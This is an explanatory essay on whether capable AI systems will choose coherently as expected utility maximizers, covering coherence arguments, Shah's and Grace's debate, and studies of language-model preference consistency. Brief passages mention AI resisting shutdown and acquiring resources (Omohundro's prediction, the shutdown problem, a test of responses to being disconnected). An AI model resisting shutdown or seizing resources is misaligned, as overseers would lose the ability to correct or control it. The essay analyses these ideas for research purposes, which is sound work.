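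Builders may choose among these designs based on performance. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make systems perform worse. If he is right about incomplete preferences, a company that builds systems with them will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, even if no trader ever exploits a gap in those preferences. Competition could then push builders back toward complete preferences. The strength of this pressure would depend on how much performance was lost and whether customers or governments were willing to accept the loss.

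## What the forecast rules out

The forecast that capable AI systems will choose as if maximizing expected utility is informative about them only if it rules out some behavior. According to the triviality argument, it rules out none, because for anything an agent might do, someone can write down a utility function that the agent maximizes by doing it. If that is right, the informativeness premise fails, and it hardly matters whether the rest of the argument works.

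### An agent that buys back its own apple

An agent with an apple pays a penny to trade it for a banana, another penny to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. It seems to have circular preferences, like the professor who paid to end up with her own contract. But suppose its tastes change from hour to hour, so that it gets the following utilities from holding each item.

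| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Banana | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrot | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose each trade costs the agent a penny, and each penny it spends lowers its utility by 1. If it makes all three trades, it gets 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3. It gets 2 if it keeps its apple throughout, 1 if it stops at the banana, and 2 if it stops at the carrot. So its best option is to buy back its own apple. Its preferences aren't circular, because "an apple in hour 1" and "an apple in hour 3" are different outcomes.

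People often have preferences like this. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This is not a money pump, because the traveler wanted to spend time in Paris and then come back.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a completely general version of this move. We can assign any creature, even one that just twitches on the ground, a utility of 1 for doing what it actually does in each situation and 0 for doing anything else, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far. Each twitch then has an expected utility of 1 and every alternative has 0, so the creature maximizes expected utility. Shah concluded that being an expected utility maximizer doesn't imply being goal-directed, which roughly means behaving in the way we intuitively recognize as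 pursuing a goal.

The forecaster cannot avoid this just by fixing the utilities in advance, because an observer who may assign any beliefs can still make almost any bet look sensible. Suppose a woman cares only about money and pays $1 for a ticket that will pay $2 if a coin lands heads fifty times in a row. This is a terrible bet if she believes the coin is fair, but an excellent one if she is sure it has two heads.

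People want to draw conclusions from the forecast, so it has to rule something out. If intelligence settled everything about how a system chooses except its utility function, developers could influence the system only through that function, and they could discard any safety method that worked another way. But both a system that lets people switch it off and one that resists have utility functions in Shah's sense, so developers can't tell which they have just from learning that it maximizes expected utility.

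### Two kinds of nothing

The same move makes the Allais choices consistent. With Gamble 2, a person who draws ticket 1 gets nothing after giving up a certain $500,000. With Gamble 4, the same ticket also pays nothing, but there was no certain fortune to give up. Suppose these are different outcomes, and the first is worse. Let the utilities be 1 for $2,500,000, 0.9 for $500,000, 0 for ordinary nothing and −0.5 for nothing after giving up a certain fortune. Then

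EU(Gamble 1) = 0.9

EU(Gamble 2) = 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.896

EU(Gamble 3) = 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0 = 0.099

EU(Gamble 4) = 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.100

A person with these utilities should choose Gambles 1 and 4. The earlier proof that no utility function fits that pair of choices depends on "nothing" being the same outcome in every gamble, so it no longer applies.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, think this is too easy because the redescription is usually incomplete. Someone who regrets giving up the certain $500,000 should presumably also feel some regret if they take it and then draw one of tickets 2 to 11, which would have paid $2,500,000. If that regret lowers the utility of the outcome by only 0.05, the expected utility of Gamble 1 falls to 0.895, which is less than that of Gamble 2, and the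 Allais choices no longer maximize expected utility. The result therefore depends on the relative size of the two regrets, and a theorist who includes only one of them is choosing the result.

Their second complaint is that the choices no longer violate the axiom only because it no longer applies to them. Once the outcomes differ, Gambles 2 and 4 don't match on tickets 1 to 11, so the sure-thing principle doesn't connect the two choices, and a theorist can't claim that it explains why people choose 1 and 4. Savage worried that repairs like this could make the theory tautological as a description. Tversky, whom Baccelli and Mongin quote, thought that without some constraint on the outcomes the theory would also become empty as a norm.

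The agent must now also have preferences over lotteries that no one could ever face. One such lottery pays "nothing, after giving up a certain fortune" half the time, in a situation where nobody offered a certain fortune. The more of an agent's history its outcomes include, the more of the preferences that the axioms govern are about impossible choices, and the less the axioms constrain the possible ones.

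### What it is rational to care about

John Broome proposed a limit on redescription, using the example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But when he has to choose between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying would be cowardly. Maurice's preferences seem to form a circle. He can break it by distinguishing staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, which he likes best, from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, which he likes least.

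Broome saw that if Maurice may always do this, transitivity no longer constrains anybody. He therefore counted two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, a limit that Gustafsson also uses. If it is rational for Maurice to care about cowardice, staying at home counts as two different outcomes and his preferences are consistent. Otherwise it counts as one, and he violates transitivity. The Allais case similarly depends on whether it is rational to mind getting nothing more strongly when one could have had a fortune for certain. People who think it is can defend the Allais choices without giving up independence, and people who think it isn't can still call them a mistake.

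This answer restores some content to the norm, but it requires a judgment about reasons that the axioms don't supply. A forecaster can't use it. Suppose a system values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days, for no reason that anyone would accept. Under Broome's principle, we can't count a red ball on Tuesday as a separate outcome, so the system looks incoherent. But if it reliably pays more on Tuesdays, a forecaster should count the outcomes separately to predict what it will buy. The principle can also separate outcomes that a forecaster should treat as the same. It may be rational to mind having given up a certain fortune, but a system that keeps no record of the offers it has refused can't respond to the difference. If such a system chooses Gambles 1 and 4, we can't explain its choices by counting "nothing, after giving up a certain fortune" as a separate outcome.

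So a forecaster needs a limit based on facts about the system. Baccelli and Mongin discuss such a principle, drawn from the work of the philosopher James Dreier, which separates two outcomes if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them. They prefer it to Broome's, but they point out that using it requires establishing that the agent can tell the outcomes apart as the theorist does and ranks them as the theorist supposes. Dreier suggested asking the agent. That might work for Maurice, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it would work for a typical Allais chooser, who may say that regret mattered without having any view on whether winning nothing can be more than one outcome.

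There must also be evidence for the preference besides the choice it is supposed to explain. Otherwise the principle can fit any behavior, even that of Shah's twitching creature. For example, a system that really minds missing a guaranteed fortune should pay something to avoid being offered the fortune before it plays Gamble 2. If it won't pay anything, the observer probably invented the extra outcome.

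### Possible limits for a forecast

The obvious limit is to allow only simple utility functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related proposal, that what an agent prefers should be settled by trading off how well a description fits its preferences as a whole against how simple the description is. There is also a physical reason to expect some simplicity. A creature that has made 100 yes-or-no observations could have had any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) histories. To respond to each one with an arbitrary, unrelated twitch, it would need a table with that many entries. No machine could store such a table, so real systems must follow some shorter rule.

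But a very simple utility function can reward following a rule, such as "always take the option on the left", rather than achieving a goal. An agent with that function would ignore where its choices led. The dangerous behavior that Omohundro predicted, such as acquiring resources and resisting being switched off, comes much more naturally from a simple utility function like the number of chess games won. That function sets no limit on when or where the games take place or how many are enough, so more computers and more running time will nearly always help. A system whose only goal is to win this afternoon's game satisfies the four axioms just as well, but has much less use for either. The prediction about resources therefore depends on the scope of the goal, which the axioms do not restrict.

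Another possibility is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, regardless of how the world got there. The agent with the apple would then be incoherent, at least if having an apple counts as the same outcome at any hour, and so would Yudkowsky's passenger who takes three taxis and ends up where he started. But this limit also excludes goals that many people have. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No single moment settles whether they succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be missing or false. A musician who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely believing that she played the rest. People who care about keeping their promises care about the past as well as the result, and so might an AI service whose builders want it to finish within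 a fixed time and budget.

The limit is more reasonable for distant goals. A person saving for a house usually doesn't care which of two equally good jobs the money came from, so most of the steps are interchangeable to her. If an AI system had a distant goal, its choices in the meantime might look much like choices about states. But this again assumes something about the system's goals that the theorem doesn't establish.

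A more promising limit would count two histories as the same outcome if no builder, user or training process would ever treat them differently. Presumably nobody cares whether a creature twitches left-right-left or right-left-left, so the two sequences are one outcome, and no permitted utility function can rank one above the other. An observer then can't defend the twitching as rational by saying that the creature wanted that exact sequence. Builders do care about money and fuel, so wasting them can count as a failure to maximize expected utility.

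Critics reply that this limit gets its content from facts about builders, so anyone who knows those facts can predict the system's behavior without mentioning coherence. That seems only half right. If we know a company wants its trading program to make money, we can already guess that the program will try to. If we also assume coherence, we can predict that it won't buy back its own apple or accept a risk in one market that it would pay to avoid in another. These are real predictions that could be wrong. They also depend on the program having roughly the preferences its builders wanted, which training doesn't guarantee.

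### Reading coherence off real behavior

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom Grace lists among those who agree with Shah, took the doubts further in 2019. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment, with known odds, whereas an observer sees choices made one after another by an agent whose beliefs are unknown. It is surprisingly hard to say how to connect those choices to the preferences the axioms describe.

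Even a limit to states helps less than one would expect, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. The passenger who comes back to Berkeley is a little older, may be sunburned, and remembers the trip. Similarly, someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later has, strictly speaking, turned down an ice cream and then accepted an ice cream plus the memory of having turned one down. We would usually say that they changed their mind or were never consistent, because we ignore the memory, which rarely matters to people. An AI system might well care about it, sometimes with good reason, since a small piece of information from exploring can be worth a lot.

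Indifference also makes it hard to say what the forecast rules out. An agent that is indifferent between two options may take either, so an agent that is indifferent between all options can do anything without violating an axiom. Advanced systems surely won't be indifferent to most of what they do, but someone still has to decide how much indifference is too much. The forecast must also require that the agent's beliefs be reasonable, since almost any behavior can be explained by some set of beliefs, and there is no agreement on what counts as reasonable.

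The forecast is now roughly that a capable system will choose consistently among outcomes, sorted as people would sort them, provided its beliefs are reasonable and it isn't indifferent to too much. This rules out some behavior, but no theorem supports it. One response is to stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment and doesn't exclude any goals that people have. That is more honest if we have only a record of behavior, but it is less clearly right if we can also learn something about what goes on inside the system.

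### Grace's reply

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace tries to identify that connection. She first argues that Shah addresses what is logically possible, whereas a forecaster wants to know what is likely. Coherence might make some kinds of behavior much more common than others even if it rules none out.

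Her second point is that an agent can look coherent without being coherent. She supposes that the twitching creature, which she calls Alex, has actual preferences that its twitching doesn't serve. An observer can invent a utility function that fits every twitch, but Alex isn't trying to maximize that function. If Alex can notice that its twitching conflicts with its preferences and correct this, it will start to behave differently. Similarly, two parked cars can look the same from outside. In one, a couple are happily sitting together. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. We would expect the second car to drive off eventually.

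Grace also gives the more realistic example of a program that buys gym memberships. It agrees to one at $5 a week, upgrades to one at $7 a week that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, for a membership whose morning classes its owner can't attend. The program may like agreeing to things, but if it wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and only weighs these differently in each comparison, then by its own preferences it is giving money away.

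Grace guesses that such a program would end up much as it was, only less conflicted. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding dolphins. A company that goes through three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort undoing its own work. A more coherent program would waste less effort, and so move the world further in whatever direction it is pushing. Grace therefore expects pressure toward coherence to be, on average, pressure toward goal-directed behavior, and so at least weakly toward risk.

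She is right that Shah's argument leaves this possibility open, but how much her reply supports the forecast depends heavily on her assumption that AI systems will start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. If they do, more coherent versions of them will probably care about those things too. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about AI development. An agent can also become less wasteful without obeying the axioms. It can avoid the losses from Allais's choices by keeping to its plans, which would make it more effective without making it an expected utility maximizer.

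Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and she observes that humans are still incoherent about Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. If a system has nothing like preferences, only tendencies to behave in certain ways, the argument may not apply to it directly. She also agrees that the system that loves red balls on Tuesdays is consistent and has no reason of its own to change. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have done worse than they could have, so the owner has a reason to retrain the system until it sorts outcomes as the owner does. That gives some support to the limit based on what builders care about.

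### Whether a system could have preferences and be incoherent

Grace's reply requires that Alex have preferences apart from what Alex does. The philosopher Donald Davidson would have asked how anyone could know what they were. Davidson had run experiments on choice with Patrick Suppes in the 1950s, and he came to doubt that any experiment could clearly show that a person had circular preferences at a single time. He argued that we can attribute a preference to someone only as part of a set of attitudes that mostly fit together. He compared this to measuring length. If a first stick seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would conclude that we had measured badly or that a stick had changed, not that lengths can be circular.

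On this view, an interpreter who sees an agent buy back its own apple should suspect that its tastes vary with the hour or that it has changed its mind. Explaining the behavior this way looked like a trick for saving the theory, but on this view it is part of ordinary interpretation. Dennett's intentional strategy, which starts by assuming rationality, leads to much the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position in decision theory, which treats expected utility as a way to organize a description of an agent's beliefs and desires rather than a standard the agent could fail to meet.

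If this is right, the forecast is nearly true by definition. Any AI system to which we can attribute preferences will be roughly coherent, because otherwise we couldn't have attributed them. A system to which we couldn't attribute preferences would count as having none, so it wouldn't be a counterexample. Grace partly concedes this in a footnote, where she wonders whether incoherent "preferences" should be called preferences and suggests talking about decision criteria instead, such as "given X and Y, choose X". With that change, her reply still seems to work, because a program could contain three such rules that conflict, and an engineer might find them by reading its code.

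But a forecaster learns little if anything with preferences is coherent by definition. We can interpret people who are only roughly rational, even if their preferences violate independence. If a person chooses Gambles 1 and 4 because she hates to risk a certain fortune, we understand her easily and can predict her choices among similar gambles. The definition also applies to dogs and small children as much as to advanced AI. If everything with preferences is already coherent in this sense, then becoming more capable can't be what makes a system coherent, and there is nothing left for the reflection, loss and design routes to explain.

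Definitions can't settle whether a fairly simple utility function predicts a system's choices. To test this, someone could describe the outcomes in advance, fit such a function to some of the choices, and see whether it predicts the rest. Shah's utility function for the twitching creature would fail this test, because nobody can write it down until the twitching is over.

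## How consistent the choices of current AI systems are

Researchers have run this kind of test on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them choose between pairs of described outcomes. A utility function fitted to some of a model's choices usually predicts the rest. This is good evidence that the models are consistent in paired comparisons, but the evidence that they are consistent in gambles and behavior is much weaker. A model that ranks outcomes consistently may still violate the axioms for gambles, and it may act in ways that have little to do with its ranking.

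The newest models tested, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also predate the leading systems of late 2026. The trend from weaker to stronger models therefore matters more for a forecast about capable systems than any one model's score.

### Paired comparisons

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that a model would choose each one.

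They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better than y on average and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

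Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues sampled outcomes in threes and estimated that the largest models' preferences among them formed a circle less than 1% of the time. A model that tossed a fair coin for each pair would produce a circle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

This supports the idea that more capable systems are more coherent, but it covers only part of what the axioms require. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how confidently a model chose. But an agent that is indifferent between two options satisfies completeness without choosing confidently, and an agent with a preferential gap still has to answer "A" or "B". As in the umbrella example, a ranking of outcomes that are certain doesn't determine what to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Allais and Savage both thought rationality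 required transitive choices, so finding them in a model doesn't favor either side.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test with some of the same statements. They used Opus 4.6 to write weaker and stronger versions of each statement, forming a "ladder" of seven steps from worst to best, such as from a severe recession to a mild one. They kept 100 ladders after people and another model, GPT-5.5, checked them. They then compared each step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. A model that prefers a moderate recession to some other misfortune should also prefer a mild recession to it.

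For each ladder and each outside statement, Ajayi and colleagues checked whether the model chose the ladder's statement at least as often at every step up. A sequence failed if this rate dropped at any step. The table shows the percentage of the 3,000 sequences that passed, for the models they tested both with and without reasoning, which means writing out intermediate thoughts before answering.

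| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family weren't always more consistent. The medium-sized Mini did better than the full model with or without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. When GPT-5.4 with reasoning compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 99.4% of the time, so the failures weren't due to confusion about which steps were better. Its preferences were sometimes circular, in that it would prefer the mild recession to the moderate one, the moderate one to the other misfortune, and the other misfortune to the mild recession.

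These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem. Outcomes picked at random are usually far apart in value, so a model rarely prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Neighboring steps on a ladder are close in value, and a model fails the whole sequence if it makes a single dip. If a model had an independent 5% chance of a dip at each of the six steps up, it would pass 0.95⁶ of the time, or about 74%, which is almost exactly Mini's score with reasoning. A forecaster could fairly call such a model roughly coherent, but it would not satisfy transitivity.

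A high score may also partly reflect a lack of sensitivity. If a model rejects all seven steps in favor of the outside statement, its sequence is flat and passes. Such choices may be coherent, but they are an easy way to pass. The average curves for Opus 4.6 were nearly flat, and with reasoning only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning also made such trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from models choosing or rejecting the whole ladder more firmly.

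Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. This holds within the GPT-5.4 family, where even Nano with reasoning beat the full model without it. But reasoning helped Nemotron and Opus only slightly, and it made GLM-4.5 worse. Scores also varied by subject. Models with reasoning averaged 89% on statements about life and species but 39% on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from. That is plausible, but there were only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

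This is only loosely relevant to the reflection route. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people that their answers conflicted with each other, whereas reasoning only gives a model more time to think about one comparison. We therefore can't tell which preference the model would give up if it saw the conflict, or whether it would want to give up either.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied how firmly models hold their preferences. They asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. One option might offer an expected 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single token, the unit of text they produce at each step, so they could not write out any reasoning first.

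Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score. If the scores for answers A and B are u(A) and u(B), the odds of A against B are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u(A) − u(B)) / τ)

where τ is the "temperature", a setting for how random the output is. For models whose inner workings are public, Buchanan and Foster could therefore read the strength of a preference directly. For the others they estimated it from repeated choices.

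The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and they reliably rejected investments that offered less return for more risk. But moving an option to another place in the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Suppose an option gets an extra 0.5 points for being listed first. If it is otherwise 3 points ahead, the model will nearly always choose it wherever it appears. If it is otherwise 0.2 points behind, the model will favor it only when it is listed first. This explains how a ranking can look stable while the strength of the preferences behind it is not, and why inconsistencies appear mainly when options have similar scores.

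### Gambles

None of Buchanan and Foster's six checks tests the independence axiom, only the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. For completeness, they asked models to choose between options such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then asked again with the options in a different order. They counted a violation if the answer changed or the model called the options incomparable. For transitivity, they had models compare every pair among three options, some of them moral ones, such as telling a lie that saves a life. For continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and checked whether the model switched its choice only once. For independence, they checked whether mixing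 two gambles with the same third one reversed the model's choice.

Models with reasoning did better than models without it, which often failed even basic requirements. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) says the study found widespread violations that shrink substantially when models use more reasoning. He also reports that Mazeika and colleagues found larger models broadly consistent with expected utility.

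But Tak and colleagues' test of independence doesn't show how models would choose among Allais's gambles, because they told the models to maximize their monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction and does the arithmetic correctly will satisfy independence, whatever it would have preferred without the instruction. In their example, one gamble pays $30 with a 67% chance and $10 otherwise, while the other pays $20 with a 67% chance and $10 otherwise. Anyone who likes money will take the first, including someone who chooses Gambles 1 and 4. The question can therefore reveal confusion, but not whether a model would accept a lower expected payoff in exchange for certainty.

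The continuity test had the same instruction and left out the cases that make people doubt the axiom, where one outcome is a catastrophe. Andrews notes a deeper problem: continuity places no constraint on a finite set of options. A finite test can check that a model switches its choice once as the odds improve, but that is a different requirement from continuity.

In their other experiments, Tak and colleagues gave no such instruction. When they offered Qwen3-4B, a small model, a choice between sure amounts and gambles with known odds, it chose almost exactly by average payout, as long as it could reason first. If it treated Savage's amounts the same way, it would choose Gamble 2, worth $695,000 on average, over a sure $500,000, and Gamble 4, worth $250,000 on average, over Gamble 3, worth $55,000. These choices would satisfy independence, but the model would have the same utility function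 as the gambler who staked all his money on every flip. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models that couldn't reason before answering, and all of them avoided risk to some degree. So a model's attitude to risk may depend on whether it reasons first, which would make it hard to assign the model a single utility function.

The results were different when the odds were unknown. Tak and colleagues let models bet on drawing a red ball from either an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most models nearly always chose the known urn, far more consistently than people do. Ellsberg's pattern also requires preferring the known urn when betting on black. Without that second bet, a model might have chosen the known urn because it believed the other held fewer red balls. But if the models favored the known urn for either color, as seems likely,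 they violated Savage's axioms with reasoning switched on.

They also asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell an ordinary object, such as a coffee mug, and the highest price they would pay for it. People tend to ask more as sellers than they would pay as buyers. Every model did the opposite on average, offering to pay more than it would accept. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and buy it for $10, a trader could repeatedly buy it for $8 and sell it back for $10. No real money was involved, and the models answered the two questions separately, so a model that remembered the first trade might refuse the second. Still, this is exactly the kind of violation that the loss route predicts capable systems will stop committing.

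It also isn't obvious which preferences belong to the model. When Tak and colleagues told models to pretend to feel mild fear, they never gambled. Such instructions lowered the models' scores on the axioms only modestly, so models pretending to be afraid were nearly as consistent as usual but had very different preferences. Andrews suggests testing a model for consistency only within one assigned role, such as weather forecaster. That is sensible for a test, but anyone forecasting what "the system" will do needs to specify which role it will be playing. A system that changes roles between choices could also be exploitable even if it is perfectly coherent in each role.

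Most of these tests count violations, which makes it hard to tell a slightly noisy chooser from one with a systematic bias. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proposes a graded measure, α. It assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × its expected utility). If α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it takes the best option more reliably. In simulations, Helzner recovered α quite precisely from a realistic number of choices, but recovered the agent's beliefs and utilities only poorly, because different combinations of them explain the same choices. This matters for forecasts because we could learn that a system closely tracks some expected utility without learning what it will try to bring about.

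### Training on the axioms

Andrews wants to use the axioms of a representation theorem to train models as well as to test them. Developers can check whether a model's answers satisfy the axioms without knowing which answers are right. They could therefore generate any number of artificial choice problems and penalize the model during training according to how badly its answers violate the axioms.

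The simplest version concerns probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability both to rain tomorrow and to no rain. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Andrews's penalty is the largest sure loss that a bettor could impose per dollar of total stakes. Here it is 0.1, because the model loses 20 cents on two $1 tickets. The penalty is zero if and only if the model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

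A version for preferences uses shopping choices. Suppose apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, and a model with $10 buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. It could have bought 2 apples and 4 loaves for $8. Then the prices swap, and it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves for $10, although its first basket would now cost only $8. Both times the model passed up the other basket even though it was cheaper, so no utility function that values both goods fits the two purchases. The penalty depends on how far the budgets would have to shrink before the conflict disappeared. Here they would have to shrink to 80% of their original size, which gives a penalty of 0.2.

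The third version tests beliefs and preferences together, as Savage's theory does. The model divides a budget among claims that each pay out if a particular event happens, and the prices change from round to round. The penalty is zero if and only if one set of probabilities and one risk-averse utility function can explain all the purchases. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no such tests on language models.

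This is the purest form of the design route because it writes the axioms directly into the training target. Andrews reports no training runs of his own, but others have trained models for related kinds of consistency. He cites work in which developers made a model's beliefs more consistent by penalizing inconsistencies. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a chosen risk attitude, and its choices closely matched the target. Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities to reflect the values of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political biases, including in new scenarios.

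Builders would still have to decide which preferences they want a model to have, because coherence doesn't determine them. For example, a model that spent its whole budget on apples at any price would pass the shopping test perfectly. Builders also might not want a model to satisfy all the axioms. Andrews points out that some people may consider a dislike of unknown odds desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty, and economists have worked out weaker conditions that allow it. A penalty based on those weaker conditions would produce a consistent system that doesn't maximize expected utility.

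Andrews also mentions a result that supports the loss route. When Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained a model to make accurate forecasts, its probabilities became more consistent with each other, although nobody had trained it for consistency. We would expect this if optimization pressure removes violations as a side effect. But it should work better for beliefs than for preferences, because the true frequencies of events always add up correctly, and a model that gets closer to them will tend to become more consistent. There is no comparable standard for the choice between Gambles 1 and 2 unless the builders decide how much each prize is worth.

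### Whether models act on their stated preferences

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer, as a person might be expected to. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility function to the choices. The function predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

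Then they asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate texts from Chinese. They told each model that the task was a competition and that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For half of the entries, the outcome was one the model had ranked high, and for the other half, one it had ranked low. Three other models judged the entries in pairs without being told which outcome went with which entry.

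The judges preferred the entry made for the more attractive prize 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. When Zhou and Ackerman simply stressed the importance of the competition and of doing well, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time, and 25 of the 28 combinations showed a reliable effect. This suggests that the models had room to improve and that the judges could recognize better work.

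To see what this means for the forecast, suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by d and has some cost c to the model. An expected utility maximizer would make the effort if

d × (u(prize) − u(no prize)) > c

so a better prize should, if anything, make it try harder. The models evidently had effort to spare, since a simple exhortation brought it out. Either they didn't care about the prizes in the way that their choices suggested, or they didn't believe that the prizes were real, or they cared about something else, such as following the instructions they had been given.

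The last possibility would be compatible with all four axioms. A model might maximize the expected value of doing what its user asks, and treat a question about which outcome it prefers as another request to answer. Its answers would then form a consistent ranking that had little to do with the goal behind its actions. This would be almost as bad for forecasting as incoherence, because the utility function measured from its answers wouldn't be the one that predicts its behavior.

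The consequences of winning did matter in one case, when the prize was something harmful of a kind that developers train models to oppose. The judges then preferred the model's entry to one written with no prize only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. Stated preferences seem to predict a model's other judgments about what is good better than they predict how hard it works.

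Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a closer match between what models say and what they do. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, chosen so that the model could do about half of them, and asked it each time how likely it was to succeed. The model could turn down any job, but if it took one, it earned $1 for succeeding and lost $1 for failing. If a model puts its chance of success at p, the job is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a model that cares only about average money should take it when p is above one half.

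The models roughly maximized expected utility given the chances of success they stated. But they overestimated those chances, so they took too many jobs. This is a weak test of the axioms, since any model that takes jobs when its stated chance of success is above some cutoff will pass. If success has utility 1 and failure 0, the utility of turning a job down can be set equal to that cutoff. A person who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 could also pass.

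The experiment is more informative about how models respond to losses, which some of them learned from. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made almost no profit. All the models remained overconfident, even after failing half the time. Sonnet improved mainly by becoming more cautious, and hardly got better at telling which jobs it could do. As Arkes and colleagues suspected of people, the models lost money because they were wrong rather than because they were inconsistent, so the losses mostly pushed them to correct or work around a false belief.

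### Errors on long tasks

A system that pursues one goal consistently should also fail in a consistent way if the goal is wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether models do. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, while one whose mistakes are scattered at random around the right answer scores 1.

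Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. By their own account, their most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were, if anything, less consistent.

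Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They take this to mean that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to keep moving toward it. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

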